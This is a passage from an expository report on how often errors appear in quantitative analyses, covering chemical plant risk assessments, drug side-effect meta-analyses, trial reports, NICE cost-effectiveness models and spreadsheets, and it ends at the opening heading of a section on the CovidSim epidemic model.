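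Two entries in the published tables look like mistakes. One team listed 20 truck deliveries a year at eight hours each, which is 160 hours or 1.8% of the year, but gave the share of time as 0.23%, or 20 hours. The other entry widened the range of estimates for the truck's tank. One team's estimate rose from $7.4\times10^{-9}$ to $4.7\times10^{-6}$ in the second round, although the team assumed ten deliveries a year both times. This moved the accident from the team's least likely to its fourth most likely. If the second figure should have been $4.7\times10^{-9}$, the range would be 80-fold, which would fit the report's written conclusion that nearly all the ranges had shrunk to one or two powers of ten. The report contains no comment on the jump, and its summary table repeats the 3,100-fold range.

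Duplicate analysis is therefore good at exposing vague definitions and unstated inputs, but much worse at finding arithmetic errors. A tenfold error in a tank's failure rate could go unnoticed within a 26-fold range of defensible answers. Agreement between teams doesn't rule out an error either. Two teams estimated exactly $4.8\times10^{-4}$ failures a year for the ship unloading arm because both had multiplied eight ship visits by a rate of $6\times10^{-5}$, so if that rate is wrong, both estimates are wrong. The comparison becomes a better test for mistakes once the teams have fixed their inputs, because they then have fewer legitimate reasons to disagree.

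The spread does show that a single team's error range can be too narrow. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise on system reliability, in which each team's stated error range was much narrower than the range of answers across teams. The Reactor Safety Study's error range, a factor of five, was also too narrow.

Rae and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from ASSURANCE, the earlier benchmark, and a later European exercise. They find that teams differed by up to a factor of a million and call this strong evidence that risk totals are not accurate, since a method cannot be accurate if competent people get very different answers from it. This argument holds even if nobody miscalculated. It applies best to totals that analysts compare with a fixed limit, and less to rankings, on which the ASSURANCE teams mostly agreed. Rae and colleagues also suggest that commissioning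 several analyses could be a cost-effective way to learn about a plant, because each may offer different insights even if the totals disagree.

### Predictions compared with accidents

Risk analyses can also be tested against what later happens at the plant. J. R. Taylor, a safety engineer in Denmark, has studied their quality this way for decades. An early project, *Risk Analysis of a Distillation Unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982), analysed one unit repeatedly during its design, construction and operation. *Can Process Plant QRA Reduce Risk?* (Taylor, 2016) followed up 92 plant analyses over 36 years, covering a combined 7,134 years of process-unit operation. The plants had 26 major accidents, in which 138 people died.

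Taylor puts the accident rate at 5.3 per 1,000 unit-years, about ten times what the analyses had predicted. But 26 accidents in 7,134 unit-years is 3.6 per 1,000, so the ratio is closer to seven. Taylor also gives two totals for the number of units, 371 and 449, and two counts of unpredicted accidents, five and six.

The analysts had predicted most of the accidents and recommended ways to prevent them. Plant managers often failed to carry out the recommendations, acted too late or let the old practice return. At one plant, workers removed a water hose they had used to cool a hot melting vessel. Six months later the hose was back in use, and a steam explosion killed the foreman using it. When Taylor leaves out the accidents that followed such failures, the rate falls to 0.7 per 1,000, within a factor of two of the predictions. That rate corresponds to only five accidents, so the adjustment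 removes about four-fifths of the total. The adjusted rate is a fair test of the calculations only if the analysts had assumed that managers would follow the advice.

In Taylor's view, nobody could have predicted four of the remaining accidents with the knowledge of the time. The analysts missed another accident mainly because they had left out operator and maintenance errors. Only 40 of the 92 analyses covered human error. Taylor's book *Human Error in Process Plant Design and Operations* estimates that, largely because of this gap, current methods predict only about a third of accidents at petroleum and chemical plants. Rae and colleagues cite a similar study by Suokas and Pyy, who compared the hazard analyses of several chemical plants with later accident and incident records. The analyses identified physical failures best and problems of management and design worst.

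Taylor's plants were not a random sample. They appear to be ones that his own group had analysed, with more thorough methods than is usual in commercial work, so the results may make the industry's analyses look better than they are. The study also cannot show how often analysts miscalculate. If an analyst writes one accident in a million years instead of one in 100,000, a plant that runs for 40 years will almost certainly have no such accident either way.

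### A catalogue of flaws

Rae and colleagues' "maturity model" of risk assessment lists 78 specific flaws, ranked by severity on four levels. An assessment reaches a level only if it has none of the flaws assigned to lower levels. At level one, "unrepeatable", the record is too incomplete for anyone to judge the work. At level two, "invalid", the flaws outweigh the uncertainty that the analysts set out to measure. At level three, "valid but inaccurate", the flaws distort the answer but don't dominate it. At level four, the only remaining issues are points on which competent people can disagree. Above these is an ideal level that no real assessment can reach.

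The model could separate some of the causes that the ASSURANCE report groups together. Leaving "catastrophic rupture" undefined would belong to level one, misusing a model to level two, making an arithmetic error to level three, and choosing between two defensible databases to level four. Nobody has published such a classification of the seven analyses, and it would require the teams' original reports, which the project kept confidential.

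Rae and colleagues tested the list against the nine peer reviews mentioned earlier, whose subjects included a waste landfill, gluten in food, the space shuttle and the Reactor Safety Study. All but two of the 78 flaws appeared in at least one review. Reviewers complained in six of the nine reviews that the analysts had ignored uncertainty about their own methods and models, and reported incorrect calculations in two. Only the Lewis panel reported that analysts had mishandled dependence between failures, which is surprising given how often Rae and colleagues see this flaw in their own work.

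These counts do not measure how common each flaw is. Rae and colleagues chose published reviews, and people are more likely to publish reviews of important or disputed assessments. One of the three researchers coded the reviews, and a second independently coded only some of them. They also added a flaw to the list whenever a review reported a new one, so the list was bound to cover everything in those reviews. Redoing every calculation in a random sample of assessments would give a much better estimate of the error rate.

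### Whether to keep the numbers

Some practitioners have concluded from results like these that engineers should write a reasoned argument about each major accident hazard rather than calculate its risk. They say that a calculation can omit dangers that don't fit the model or its data, even if these are much more likely than the ones it covers, and that written arguments reveal more ways to reduce risk. The accident record partly supports them. JPT's *Quantitative Risk Assessments*, an article in an oil-industry magazine, puts fires and explosions at about one per refinery every ten years, orders of magnitude above the intended level.

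Others would keep quantitative risk assessment. In the personal account *Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore experience*, Whewell, a former head of Britain's offshore safety regulator, says that decisions about the most hazardous industries require some way of quantifying and comparing risks. Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, accept that analysts' results can differ by orders of magnitude, especially when they do not assess uncertainty properly. They want analysts to give ranges instead of single values, and note that few do. Rae and colleagues also want to keep quantitative assessment but review it better, and they point out that many of the same flaws affect assessments without numbers.

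There is a stronger case for distrusting the totals than for dropping the numbers altogether. The one ASSURANCE team that counted safeguards instead of using probabilities produced the most unusual ranking. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single team and counting safeguards is cruder than a good written argument. But written arguments can also fail badly, as the safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft did, and it is hard to measure how far to trust one. Pasman and Rogers describe a study in which Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety case and found, for each method, an example where it gave an implausible answer.

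## Clinical trial results and meta-analyses of side effects

Reviews of drug side effects are easier to check than the ammonia analyses, where nobody could look up the right answer when teams disagreed about a failure rate. Most of the numbers in these reviews come from published trial reports, so anyone who has the reports can see whether the reviewers copied the numbers correctly.

In a randomised trial, doctors assign patients by chance to a treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo, and count what happens in each group. Serious side effects are usually too rare to measure in one trial, so a meta-analysis pools many trials, normally as part of a systematic review, which searches for all the studies on a question under fixed rules. For each trial, the reviewers copy how many patients were in each group and how many of them had the side effect. Dividing the risk in one group by the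 risk in the other gives the trial's risk ratio. Software then averages the ratios, giving more weight to trials that carry more information.

If the two groups are the same size in every trial, the Mantel–Haenszel method, a common way of averaging results, amounts to dividing total events in the treatment groups by total events in the comparison groups. Suppose five small trials recorded 12 deaths on a drug and 10 on placebo, for a pooled risk ratio of 1.2. If a reviewer types 1 instead of 4 for one trial's deaths on the drug, the ratio falls to 0.9, and the drug seems to lower the risk of death instead of raising it.

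### Copying errors in 829 meta-analyses

*Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) measured how often reviewers made such mistakes in 201 systematic reviews published between 2015 and the start of 2020. Each review dealt only with side effects and printed the four numbers for each trial. The reviews contained 829 meta-analyses of at least five trials each, with 10,386 trials in all. Four researchers divided up the reviews and looked for each trial's numbers in its journal article, the supplementary files, the registry ClinicalTrials.gov and drug companies' websites. They recorded an error when the review's numbers did not match the source, unless the reviewers said they had obtained data from the trial's authors. Two of them then checked everything twice more and found error rates of 0.5% to 5.4% in the team's own copying.

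The numbers for 1,762 trials, or 17%, did not match. About 67% of the meta-analyses contained at least one such trial, and 85% of the reviews contained at least one such meta-analysis. The meta-analyses had an average of 12.5 trials each. If errors occurred independently at a rate of 17%, about 90% of meta-analyses of that size would contain at least one. Some of the gap between 90% and 67% arises because the meta-analyses varied in size. The rest is probably because errors clustered, as they would if a team misread a definition and applied it to many trials.

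Xu and colleagues sorted the errors into five types:

| Type of error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 49.2% | 482 patients with heart failure instead of 68 |
| Untraceable number | 29.9% | 26 patients with heart failure, in a trial that reported 14 cardiac events of any kind |
| Assumed zero | 12.5% | No severe infections, in a trial that did not report on them |
| Wrong set of trials | 6.5% | One trial counted twice because it had two publications |
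| Swapped groups | 1.9% | Groups of 55 and 53 patients listed as 53 and 55 |

The figure of 482 was a real number from the right trial, but it counted the patients who had stopped treatment because of toxicity.

An untraceable number may be correct if the reviewers had a source they did not name. Excluding untraceable numbers lowers the error rate from 17% to 12% of trials. An assumed zero may also be correct, and excluding those as well lowers the rate to about 10%. The true rate could be slightly higher, because Xu and colleagues could not obtain the sources for 318 trials and counted those as correct.

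Errors of all types were more than twice as common in reviews of drugs (20% of trials) as in reviews of surgery, devices and other treatments (9%). Xu and colleagues suggest that a typical surgical complication, such as bleeding during the operation, is easier to define than liver damage from a drug.

### How often corrections changed the result

Xu and colleagues then redid 288 meta-analyses that contained errors but no untraceable numbers, keeping each review's statistical method and changing only the data. The size of the effect changed by at least 20% in 37 of them and by at least 50% in 13. The effect changed direction in ten, and the result gained or lost statistical significance in 19. A result is conventionally called significant if chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time.

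Some of these changes were large. In one meta-analysis, treatment appeared to almost quadruple the odds of a side effect, but after correction the odds were about the same in both groups. The changes of direction are less worrying. In the two that the paper describes, the ratio went from 0.92 to 1.11 and from 1.14 to 0.94, and neither result was significant before or after correction.

Of the 288 corrected meta-analyses, 19 (6.6%) changed statistical significance. Including the 275 that had no errors, the rate was 3.4% of the 563 meta-analyses whose correct result is known. The other 266 contained untraceable numbers, and it is unknown how many of those would change. A change of significance is only a rough measure of material error, since Xu and colleagues did not trace whether the corrections would have changed any doctor's decision or any guideline.

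*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) summarises earlier studies, which also found many errors but less effect on conclusions. Gøtzsche and others checked two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses and found an error in at least one of the two trials in 63% of the meta-analyses. Jones and others found errors in about half of the reviews they examined, and reported that every error changed a pooled result but none changed a review's conclusions. Xu and colleagues argue that errors had little effect on conclusions because the outcomes were measured on a scale, and that this does not carry over to rare events. In a trial with two deaths in one group and one in the other, recording the two deaths as one halves the risk ratio.

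### Whether a second person helps

The standard guide to systematic reviews, the Cochrane Handbook, recommends that two people extract the data separately and then compare. In 167 of the 201 reviews that Xu and colleagues examined, the reviewers said that two people had extracted the data. Reviews that reported double extraction or a second check had 0.9 times the odds of containing an error, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 2.5. This interval is wide enough to be compatible with a large benefit or with none, and the estimate depends on reviewers having described their procedure truthfully.

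In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), about 100 Chinese postgraduate students copied four numbers from each of ten drug trials and ten trials of other treatments, then paired up to compare their entries and discuss disagreements. They had made at least one error in 65% of the drug trials and 60% of the others before the comparison, and 45% and 40% still had errors afterwards. The experiment randomised which trials a student copied first, but not who received a second check, so some of the improvement may come from spending more time on the task.

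An earlier version of the same report, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), also gives the error rate for single numbers, which fell from about 35% to 22%. It would have fallen to about 12% (0.35 × 0.35) if partners had made their mistakes independently and settled every disagreement correctly, because errors would have survived only where both were wrong. The students must therefore have made many of the same mistakes, or talked each other out of correct answers. The check reduced the share of trials with wrong numbers from 52% to 30%, but the share with data matched to the wrong group rose from 10% to 13%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the pairs concentrated on whether a number was right and forgot to check which group it belonged to.

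Two older experiments compared double extraction, in which two people extract the data independently, with a quicker method, in which one person extracts the data and another checks them. In a 2006 experiment by Buscemi and others, as cited by Zhu and colleagues, the error rates were 14.5% for double extraction and 17.7% for extraction with a check. *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019), which used 26 pairs of extractors, reported rates of 15% and 16%, and its timings imply that double extraction took about an hour longer per article. So a second person probably removes a good share of the errors, but it matters much less whether that person extracts the data again or checks the first person's work.

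Mathes and colleagues made an error in their own article, although one of them extracted the data and another verified them. Their text describes the gap in the 2006 experiment as a "risk difference" of 21.7%, which would mean almost 22 percentage points. The actual gap was about three points, and 21.7% is the relative difference, as their table correctly labels it.

### Numbers in a trial report that cannot all be right

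Copying numbers correctly from a trial report does not help if the report is wrong. A reader can find some of its errors without the trial's data, because some published numbers determine others. A test statistic measures how far the data depart from what would be expected if the treatment did nothing. Together with the "degrees of freedom", which depend on the number of patients or groups, it determines the p-value, which is the probability of a departure at least that large if the treatment does nothing. Anyone with statistical software can therefore recompute the p-value and compare it with the published one.

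One *BMJ* paper reported a chi-squared statistic of 1.7 with one degree of freedom and a p-value of 0.30. The correct p-value for 1.7 is 0.19. Rounding cannot explain the difference, since any statistic between 1.65 and 1.75 gives a p-value between 0.186 and 0.199. A statistic of 1.07 does give 0.30, so 1.7 is probably a typo for 1.07.

In *Incongruence between test statistics and P values in medical papers* (2004), García-Berthou and Alcaraz checked 181 results in *Nature* and 63 in the *BMJ*. They found errors in 38% of the *Nature* papers and 25% of the *BMJ* papers. Only one of the 27 errors they could assess would have changed whether a result was significant at the 5% level. Without the raw data, they could not tell whether the statistic or the p-value was wrong. The 11% error rate that Ord and colleagues used comes from this study.

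One paper that recomputed published p-values contains errors of its own. It gives 38% as the median gap between the published and recomputed values, but also reports that the gap exceeded 10% in only 12% of cases. Both cannot be true, because a median of 38% means that at least half of the gaps were 38% or more. The authors presumably meant that 12% of the gaps exceeded a factor of ten. They also tested whether the final digits of published statistics were evenly spread, but used a model meant for continuous quantities rather than for ten separate digits. According to *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a critic named Jeng pointed this out in 2006, after readers had opened the original paper more than 25,000 times.

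Automated checking has gone furthest in psychology, where many journals require test results in a standard format that a program can read. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* covers 16,695 articles with test results. Half contained at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic, and 13% contained a gross mismatch, where the recomputed value changes whether the result is significant. Of all the p-values checked, 9.7% were mismatched and 1.4% were grossly mismatched. The 9.7% rate is close to the medical figure, but about one mismatch in seven was gross, compared with one in 27 in the much smaller medical sample. Medical papers often give a p-value without its test statistic, which makes this check impossible.

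A reported average can also be impossible. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised the GRIM test ("granularity-related inconsistency of means") to detect such averages. Suppose a trial reports that 28 patients rated their nausea in whole numbers and that the average was 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 97 gives an average that rounds to 3.46, and a total of 98 gives 3.50, so no set of ratings could produce the reported average.

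With 28 patients, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings can occur, so a wrong average with random decimals would fail the test 72% of the time. With 80 patients, it would fail 20% of the time, and with 100 or more, the test can't detect errors in averages reported to two decimals. A failed test also doesn't show which number is wrong. An average of 3.47 is impossible for 28 whole-number ratings but possible for 30 (104/30), so the error may be in the patient count instead of the average.

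### What an editor can see with patient data

Reviewers can detect many more problems when they have a spreadsheet of every patient's measurements. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), J. B. Carlisle, an anaesthetist and editor at the journal, examined 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle reported false data in 67 of the 153 trials that came with patient data (44%) and in 6 of the 373 that did not (2%). Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if its data were false enough to justify retraction after publication, and counted 40 zombies among the trials with patient data and three among the rest.

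The two groups of trials were not alike, because at first Carlisle asked for patient data mainly when a trial looked suspicious. But the difference hardly changed after March 2019, when the journal began to ask routinely for data from the countries that submitted most trials. Carlisle found false data in 59 of the 137 later trials with patient data (43%) and in 2 of the 75 without. Suspicion about particular trials therefore explains little of the difference. The choice of countries may explain some of it, and so may Carlisle's own judgement, since he both asked for the data and decided what was false. In 84% of the trials with false data, the averages published for the patients at the start of the trial looked unremarkable, which also supports the value of the spreadsheets.

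"False" here covers figures copied from other papers, repeated blocks of patients, impossible values and incorrect calculations, whether or not the authors knew about them. In one zombie trial, 21 of the 23 p-values were wrong. In another, the authors explained that a medical student had made up the data for them. The 44% therefore includes both fraud and honest error, and is far too high as an estimate of either alone.

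In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) re-examined 209 trials from the later part of Carlisle's period. They distinguished somewhat better between false data, such as repeated patients, and false results, where researchers had misreported their own data or printed something impossible. Twenty-nine trials had false results, and 27 of these were among the 138 trials with patient data, about 20% of that group. In 15 of the 29, the problems were not serious enough to justify retraction, and such trials tended to have plausible innocent explanations. Honest misreporting may therefore affect roughly one in ten trials when an editor can look at the data, but this estimate comes from one journal and depends on subjective labels.

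An editor can miss a lot even with the spreadsheet of patient data. Carlisle received the data for one trial only after editing it through five revisions. He found copied blocks by sorting the spreadsheet's 536 rows by age, height and weight, and the analysis took more than 24 hours. He already had the data for another trial but didn't notice the repeated sequences until the fourth revision.

Asking authors for their data can uncover errors before anyone else examines it. Bramley (2025), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, describes nine months in which *Anaesthesia* requested data and code for every trial it sent for peer review. Of 68 groups of authors, 59 supplied patient data, and six replied that they had found errors, presumably honest ones, in their own manuscripts. Bramley did not recompute the results, so the number of other errors is unknown.

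### Reanalyses of trial data

Another team can also redo the whole analysis if it has the patient data. *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (2014) gathered 37 published reanalyses that asked the same question as the original trial. Thirteen (35%) reached a different conclusion about which patients or how many patients doctors should treat. Nine of the 13 favoured treating more patients.

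That 35% is not an error rate, because many of the disagreements concern choices rather than mistakes. The second analysis used a different statistical approach in 18 cases and defined or measured the outcome differently in 12. Only five of the 37 reanalyses came from entirely independent teams. Researchers are also more likely to publish a reanalysis that overturns the original result. When another group requested the data behind trials in two journals with strong data-sharing rules, most of the reanalyses they could carry out largely reproduced the original results. That sample is biased the other way, because authors who doubt their own numbers have a reason not to share them.

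Recent cases also vary. *Assessing the reproducibility of American College of Surgeons National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (ACS-NSQIP) arthroplasty studies* (2025) repeated 11 observational studies of complications after joint replacement, using the same surgical database. Seven studies' conclusions changed, and 34 of the 268 risk estimates switched between harmful and protective. In 2026, critics of a trial of heat-safety training for farm workers asked for its raw data, which the authors had promised to share on reasonable request. *Mislabeling and inappropriate analysis* reports that the authors did not supply the data but reran one table themselves, this time accounting for the workers' grouping into crews. Two of the three significant effects in one of the table's models were no longer significant. The original analysis had treated workers in the same crew as independent, even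 though they share conditions. Rae and colleagues criticize the same kind of error in engineering.

*Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration routinely obtains patient data for trials that companies submit for marketing approval and reproduces the analyses itself. Reviewers of drug companies' economic models in Britain similarly work from the companies' own files. Trials started by academic investigators usually get no such check. A published trial of the painkiller celecoxib reported less major bleeding at six months than with similar drugs. The regulatory analysis used the one-year results specified in the trial's plan and did not confirm the benefit. Recomputing the six-month figures would not have exposed the problem, because they could all have been correct.

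Researchers can rerun meta-analyses more easily than trials, because the reviews often print the data. *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce 121 of them. The team had enough information to try 111, usually without contacting the original authors. But such a rerun starts from the numbers in the review, so it can expose mistakes in pooling those numbers but not in copying them from the trials. Rerunning the heart-failure meta-analysis from its published table would give the published result, still using 482 patients instead of the correct 68.

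## Drug cost-effectiveness models submitted to NICE

Reviewers of drug companies' economic models in England receive both the working file and the articles behind its numbers, so they can look for copying mistakes as well as faulty calculations. A company that wants the National Health Service to pay for a new medicine submits evidence to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether the medicine is worth its price. The main evidence is a model, often a spreadsheet, that simulates patients moving through states such as stable disease, worsening disease and death. For each period, the model multiplies the number of patients in each state by the cost of their care and, separately, by a quality-of-life score, then adds up each set of results.

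NICE measures health gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half of full quality. A model's main result is the cost-effectiveness ratio, which is the extra cost of the new medicine divided by the extra QALYs it brings. If a medicine costs £12,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds 0.5 QALYs, the ratio is £24,000 per QALY. If a mistyped survival figure produced the 0.5 and the true gain is 0.4, the correct ratio is £30,000. NICE's usual limit at the time of the studies below was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, so this one typing error could affect whether the medicine is approved.

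*Developing the guidance*, a chapter of NICE's manual, sets out the procedure. The company must supply a working model with full access to its code. NICE sends the submission to an outside group, usually academics, rather than validating it itself. The group questions the company, inspects the model, often changes and reruns it, and writes a critique, which the company checks for factual mistakes. A committee then decides, and NICE publishes the papers with confidential details removed. Other organisations taking part in the appraisal can ask for the model, but they may run it only to test its reliability and must delete it afterwards. In a tender notice, *External Assessment Group Framework*, NICE invites groups to bid for this paid work, so the reviewers answer to NICE and not to the company.

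These models measure a drug's value for money, so an error in one can waste public money or keep a useful medicine from patients, but it will not hide the risk of an accident. They are still useful evidence about safety analyses because analysts build both in much the same way, by copying data from many sources into long chains of formulas. Their errors are also unusually well recorded. Outside review is compulsory, so the record is not limited to disputed cases, and anyone can read the critiques and count the errors in them.

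### Errors in 41 appraisals

*Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models* (Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues, 2020) covers the technical errors reported in all 41 appraisals of single medicines that NICE completed in 2017. Two appraisals (5%) had no reported errors, 19 (46%) had one to four, 16 (39%) had five to nine, and four (10%) had more than ten. Taking the lowest number in each range gives a minimum of 143 errors, or about 3.5 per appraisal. Transcription and logic errors each made up 29% of all reported errors, and computational errors made up 25%.

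Every company had validated its model in at least one way before submitting it, but 39 of the 41 models still contained at least one error. This count doesn't measure how effective the companies' checks were, because they may have removed many other errors.

In eight appraisals (20%), the committee's final document mentioned an error. All eight medicines received a positive recommendation, so there is no sign that these errors led to a rejection. But the committees already knew about the errors when they decided, and an error can also matter without blocking a medicine, because a company can respond to a worse cost-effectiveness ratio by cutting its price. *The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus, 2017) covers 100 appraisals from 2009 to 2014. In 23 of them, the company offered a discount or similar scheme after the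 committee's first decision, and the recommendation then improved in 15.

In an earlier study, *Technical Errors in Cost-Effectiveness Models*, Trueman and Livings (2013) searched the guidance documents from 102 appraisals and found technical errors in 39 (38%). Of the 47 errors they found, 47% were computational, 17% were errors of logic and 13% were transcription errors. They counted an error only if the review group had found it and the committee had noted it, which probably explains most of the gap between 38% and 95%. In Radeva and colleagues' sample, the rate drops from 95% to 20% if only the final documents count.

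### How modellers explain their errors

For *Avoiding and identifying errors in health technology assessment models* (2010), Chilcott, Tappenden and colleagues interviewed 12 people who build such models in universities and companies. When defining an error, the modellers tended to exclude matters of judgement and focus on slips and lapses, such as typing a wrong number or forgetting a step. Yet they spent less than 20% of their discussion of error types on slips and lapses. When they discussed how modelling could lead to a bad decision, they spent 70% of the discussion on earlier stages, such as defining the question and deciding how to represent the disease. These percentages measure what 12 people talked about rather than how often errors occurred, but they suggest that the errors easiest to count are not the ones that worry modellers most.

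The modellers also broadly agreed that whether a mistake counts as an error depends partly on its effect on the decision. Someone who holds this view may not record a harmless typing mistake, which is one reason different people's error counts are hard to compare.

The interviewees said they look for errors by asking whether the results seem reasonable, comparing inputs with their sources, having a second person program the model separately, and changing inputs to see whether the outputs change as they should. For example, if an analyst sets every quality-of-life score to zero, the model should produce zero QALYs. If it still produces some, a formula somewhere is not using the scores, but the test does not show which one. Chilcott and colleagues note that most of the methods similarly show signs of an error without making its cause clear. The interviews also suggested that more time and money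 would not necessarily improve checking unless it became a higher priority.

Companies can now pay for an outside check of their models before they submit them. In December 2017 NICE launched PRIMA, a service that gives the company a report, a completed checklist and a working copy of its model with proposed corrections. Its effect would be fairly easy to measure by comparing the errors that review groups later report in models that had and had not been through the service.

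### How far corrections moved the results

In Carroll and colleagues' sample, the review groups produced 798 new cost-effectiveness ratios across the 93 reports with at least one reanalysis. They changed a matter of judgement, such as which of two reasonable data sources to use, more often (89% of reports) than they corrected something they considered unequivocally wrong (about 35%).

The two corrected errors that Carroll and colleagues quote had tiny effects. In one model, the company calculated the proportion of all trial patients whose treatment failed, but applied it only to patients who were still alive. Correcting this raised the cost-effectiveness ratio by £19. In an appraisal of the cancer drug pemetrexed, correcting an arithmetic error raised the ratio from £33,732 to £33,817, or about 0.25%. All of the review group's changes together, most of which were not arithmetic corrections,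 raised the original ratio by 40%, to £47,239. The group attributed this increase to 35% more extra cost and 2% fewer extra QALYs, but those changes would give a ratio of about £46,500.

Two examples are too few to establish the usual size of a correction, and Carroll and colleagues recommend a separate study of how much outright errors change the ratio. Such a study would be difficult with the published papers alone, because corrected models often contained other changes, which kept Trueman and Livings from isolating the effect of errors. *Venetoclax for Treating Chronic Lymphocytic Leukaemia* describes a typical case. The review group corrected the patients' starting age, the proportion of men and the way the model applied some treatment effects. In the same reanalysis, it replaced the company's survival data for the comparison group and lowered a quality-of-life score. The ratios rose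 substantially, to £55,476 and £77,779 for two groups of patients, but readers cannot tell from these totals how much of the rise came from the errors.

A disputed choice can overturn a result even if the company's arithmetic is correct. Carroll, Houten and colleagues (2017), in *What Is the evidence from past National Institute of Health and Care*, looked at 26 medicines that the company had found to be either both cheaper and better or below £10,000 per QALY. The NICE committee initially rejected seven of them but later approved all seven, three for fewer patients than the company had wanted. One of the seven was aripiprazole for teenagers with schizophrenia. The company had reported £6,200 per QALY compared with one existing drug, but the committee thought a different drug was the right comparison, which raised the ratio above £30,000.

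The findings are similar in Canada. According to *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios*, reviewers of cancer drugs most often objected that the company had modelled too long a period, and next most often disputed the quality-of-life scores.

Pure spreadsheet mistakes can be large, though. *Implementing parallel spreadsheet models for health policy decisions* describes an experiment with several versions of one model of HIV care. Revising the model generally introduced unintentional errors, which nearly doubled one projection. This matters for NICE because its procedure often involves revision. In Carroll and colleagues' sample, 60 of the 81 appraisals that had a first draft decision needed further work before the final one. Each new version of a model can introduce errors that were not in the one the review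 group first inspected.

### What inspectors find in other spreadsheets

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected studies of spreadsheet errors for decades. His *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that 967 people working alone in 14 laboratory studies made errors in 3.9% of cells on average. Rates for computer code are similar, at 1.9% to 3.7% of lines in four large collections of industrial inspections. Intensive audits, mostly by commercial firms, found errors in 94% of 85 working spreadsheets, almost the same as Radeva and colleagues' 95%. The match is partly a coincidence, because auditors may see an unrepresentative set of spreadsheets and do not all count the same things as errors.

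An error rate per cell can overstate the number of separate mistakes, because one mistake often affects several cells. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) cites an audit of 50 working spreadsheets in which each error affected about ten cells on average.

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, inspectors found an average of 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet. Some errors were much harder to find than others. In one study of experienced developers, fewer than 10% found three of the 14 errors, fewer than 60% found even the simplest ones, and nobody found all 14. Omissions are especially hard to notice because there is no wrong cell to look at. In another study, experienced users worked faster than novices but found no more errors.

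*Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), also by Panko, cites an experiment in which individuals found 63% of errors and groups of three found 83%. If the three had missed errors independently, they would together have found about 95% ($1-0.37^3$), so they must have tended to miss the same ones. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), students worked alone, and the researchers then pooled the results of every possible set of three. The pooled sets found 81% of errors on average. In Panko's experiment, too, the whole gain came from combining what individuals had already found. Meetings therefore seem to add little to separate inspections when the aim is to find errors.

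### Errors missing from the counts

Nobody knows what share of the errors in a drug model a NICE review group finds. If review groups found 60%, the 143 or more errors in Radeva and colleagues' sample would imply at least 95 unreported ones. That number would fall to about 29 if they found 83%. Both are rough guesses, because the percentages come from experiments on small spreadsheets, often with planted errors. A review group has more expertise than the typical participant in those experiments, but it must inspect a much larger file and also assess the medical evidence.

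The two appraisals without reported errors may also have had errors in their models. If a model contains three errors and the group has an independent 60% chance of finding each one, it will miss all three about 6% of the time ($0.4^3$). That is close to the observed share of appraisals without reported errors, which is two out of 41, or 5%.

Panko's rates per cell also suggest that many errors are never published. If 1% of a model's 1,000 different formulas are wrong when first written, the model starts with about ten errors, well above the minimum average of 3.5 that review groups reported. The company may have removed the rest before submission, or the review group may have missed them, and the published counts are not enough to tell which.

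Review groups may also leave out errors they found, because the committee they write for has to make a decision and has little use for a list of harmless ones. A short list of errors is not a reliable sign of a good model. Seven of the 100 reports that Carroll and colleagues studied contained no reanalysis, which they note can happen when a model is very good or when it is too poor to be worth reanalysing. Errors reported by mistake are probably a smaller problem, because the company can dispute the group's claims.

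NICE could estimate the number of missed errors by having two groups check a few models independently and comparing the errors they find (the capture-recapture method). Repeating the 2017 count would also be useful. In *Prioritising Pre-Submission Investment*, Wynne-McHardy, Hansson Hedblom and colleagues used AI to help extract criticisms from the papers of 114 appraisals from 2025, but they recorded broad kinds of methodological criticism, not technical errors.

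AI tools might also do some of the inspection. In NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025), a tool built on OpenAI's o4-mini applied a 14-item checklist to an asthma treatment model that NICE had developed. The model passed 12 items according to both the tool and a human checker, and one item did not apply. The tool failed the model on the remaining item, which sets quality-of-life scores to zero, because the person who set up the test had left some scores unchanged. The model passed after NICE corrected the set-up. The trial showed that the tool could interpret routine tests, but it could not measure how many errors a checker would miss, because the model had no known errors. Planting errors in a real drug model would measure how many newer AI systems and the review groups miss.

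## The CovidSim epidemic model

In March 2020, outside scientists could not inspect the program behind the best-known forecast of Britain's COVID-19 epidemic, whereas NICE's reviewers receive a company's working model before the decision that depends on it. Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published the forecast in *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) on 16 March, a week before the country locked down, but released no code until April. The report estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States would die if nobody did anything to slow the virus.

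### What Report 9 calculated

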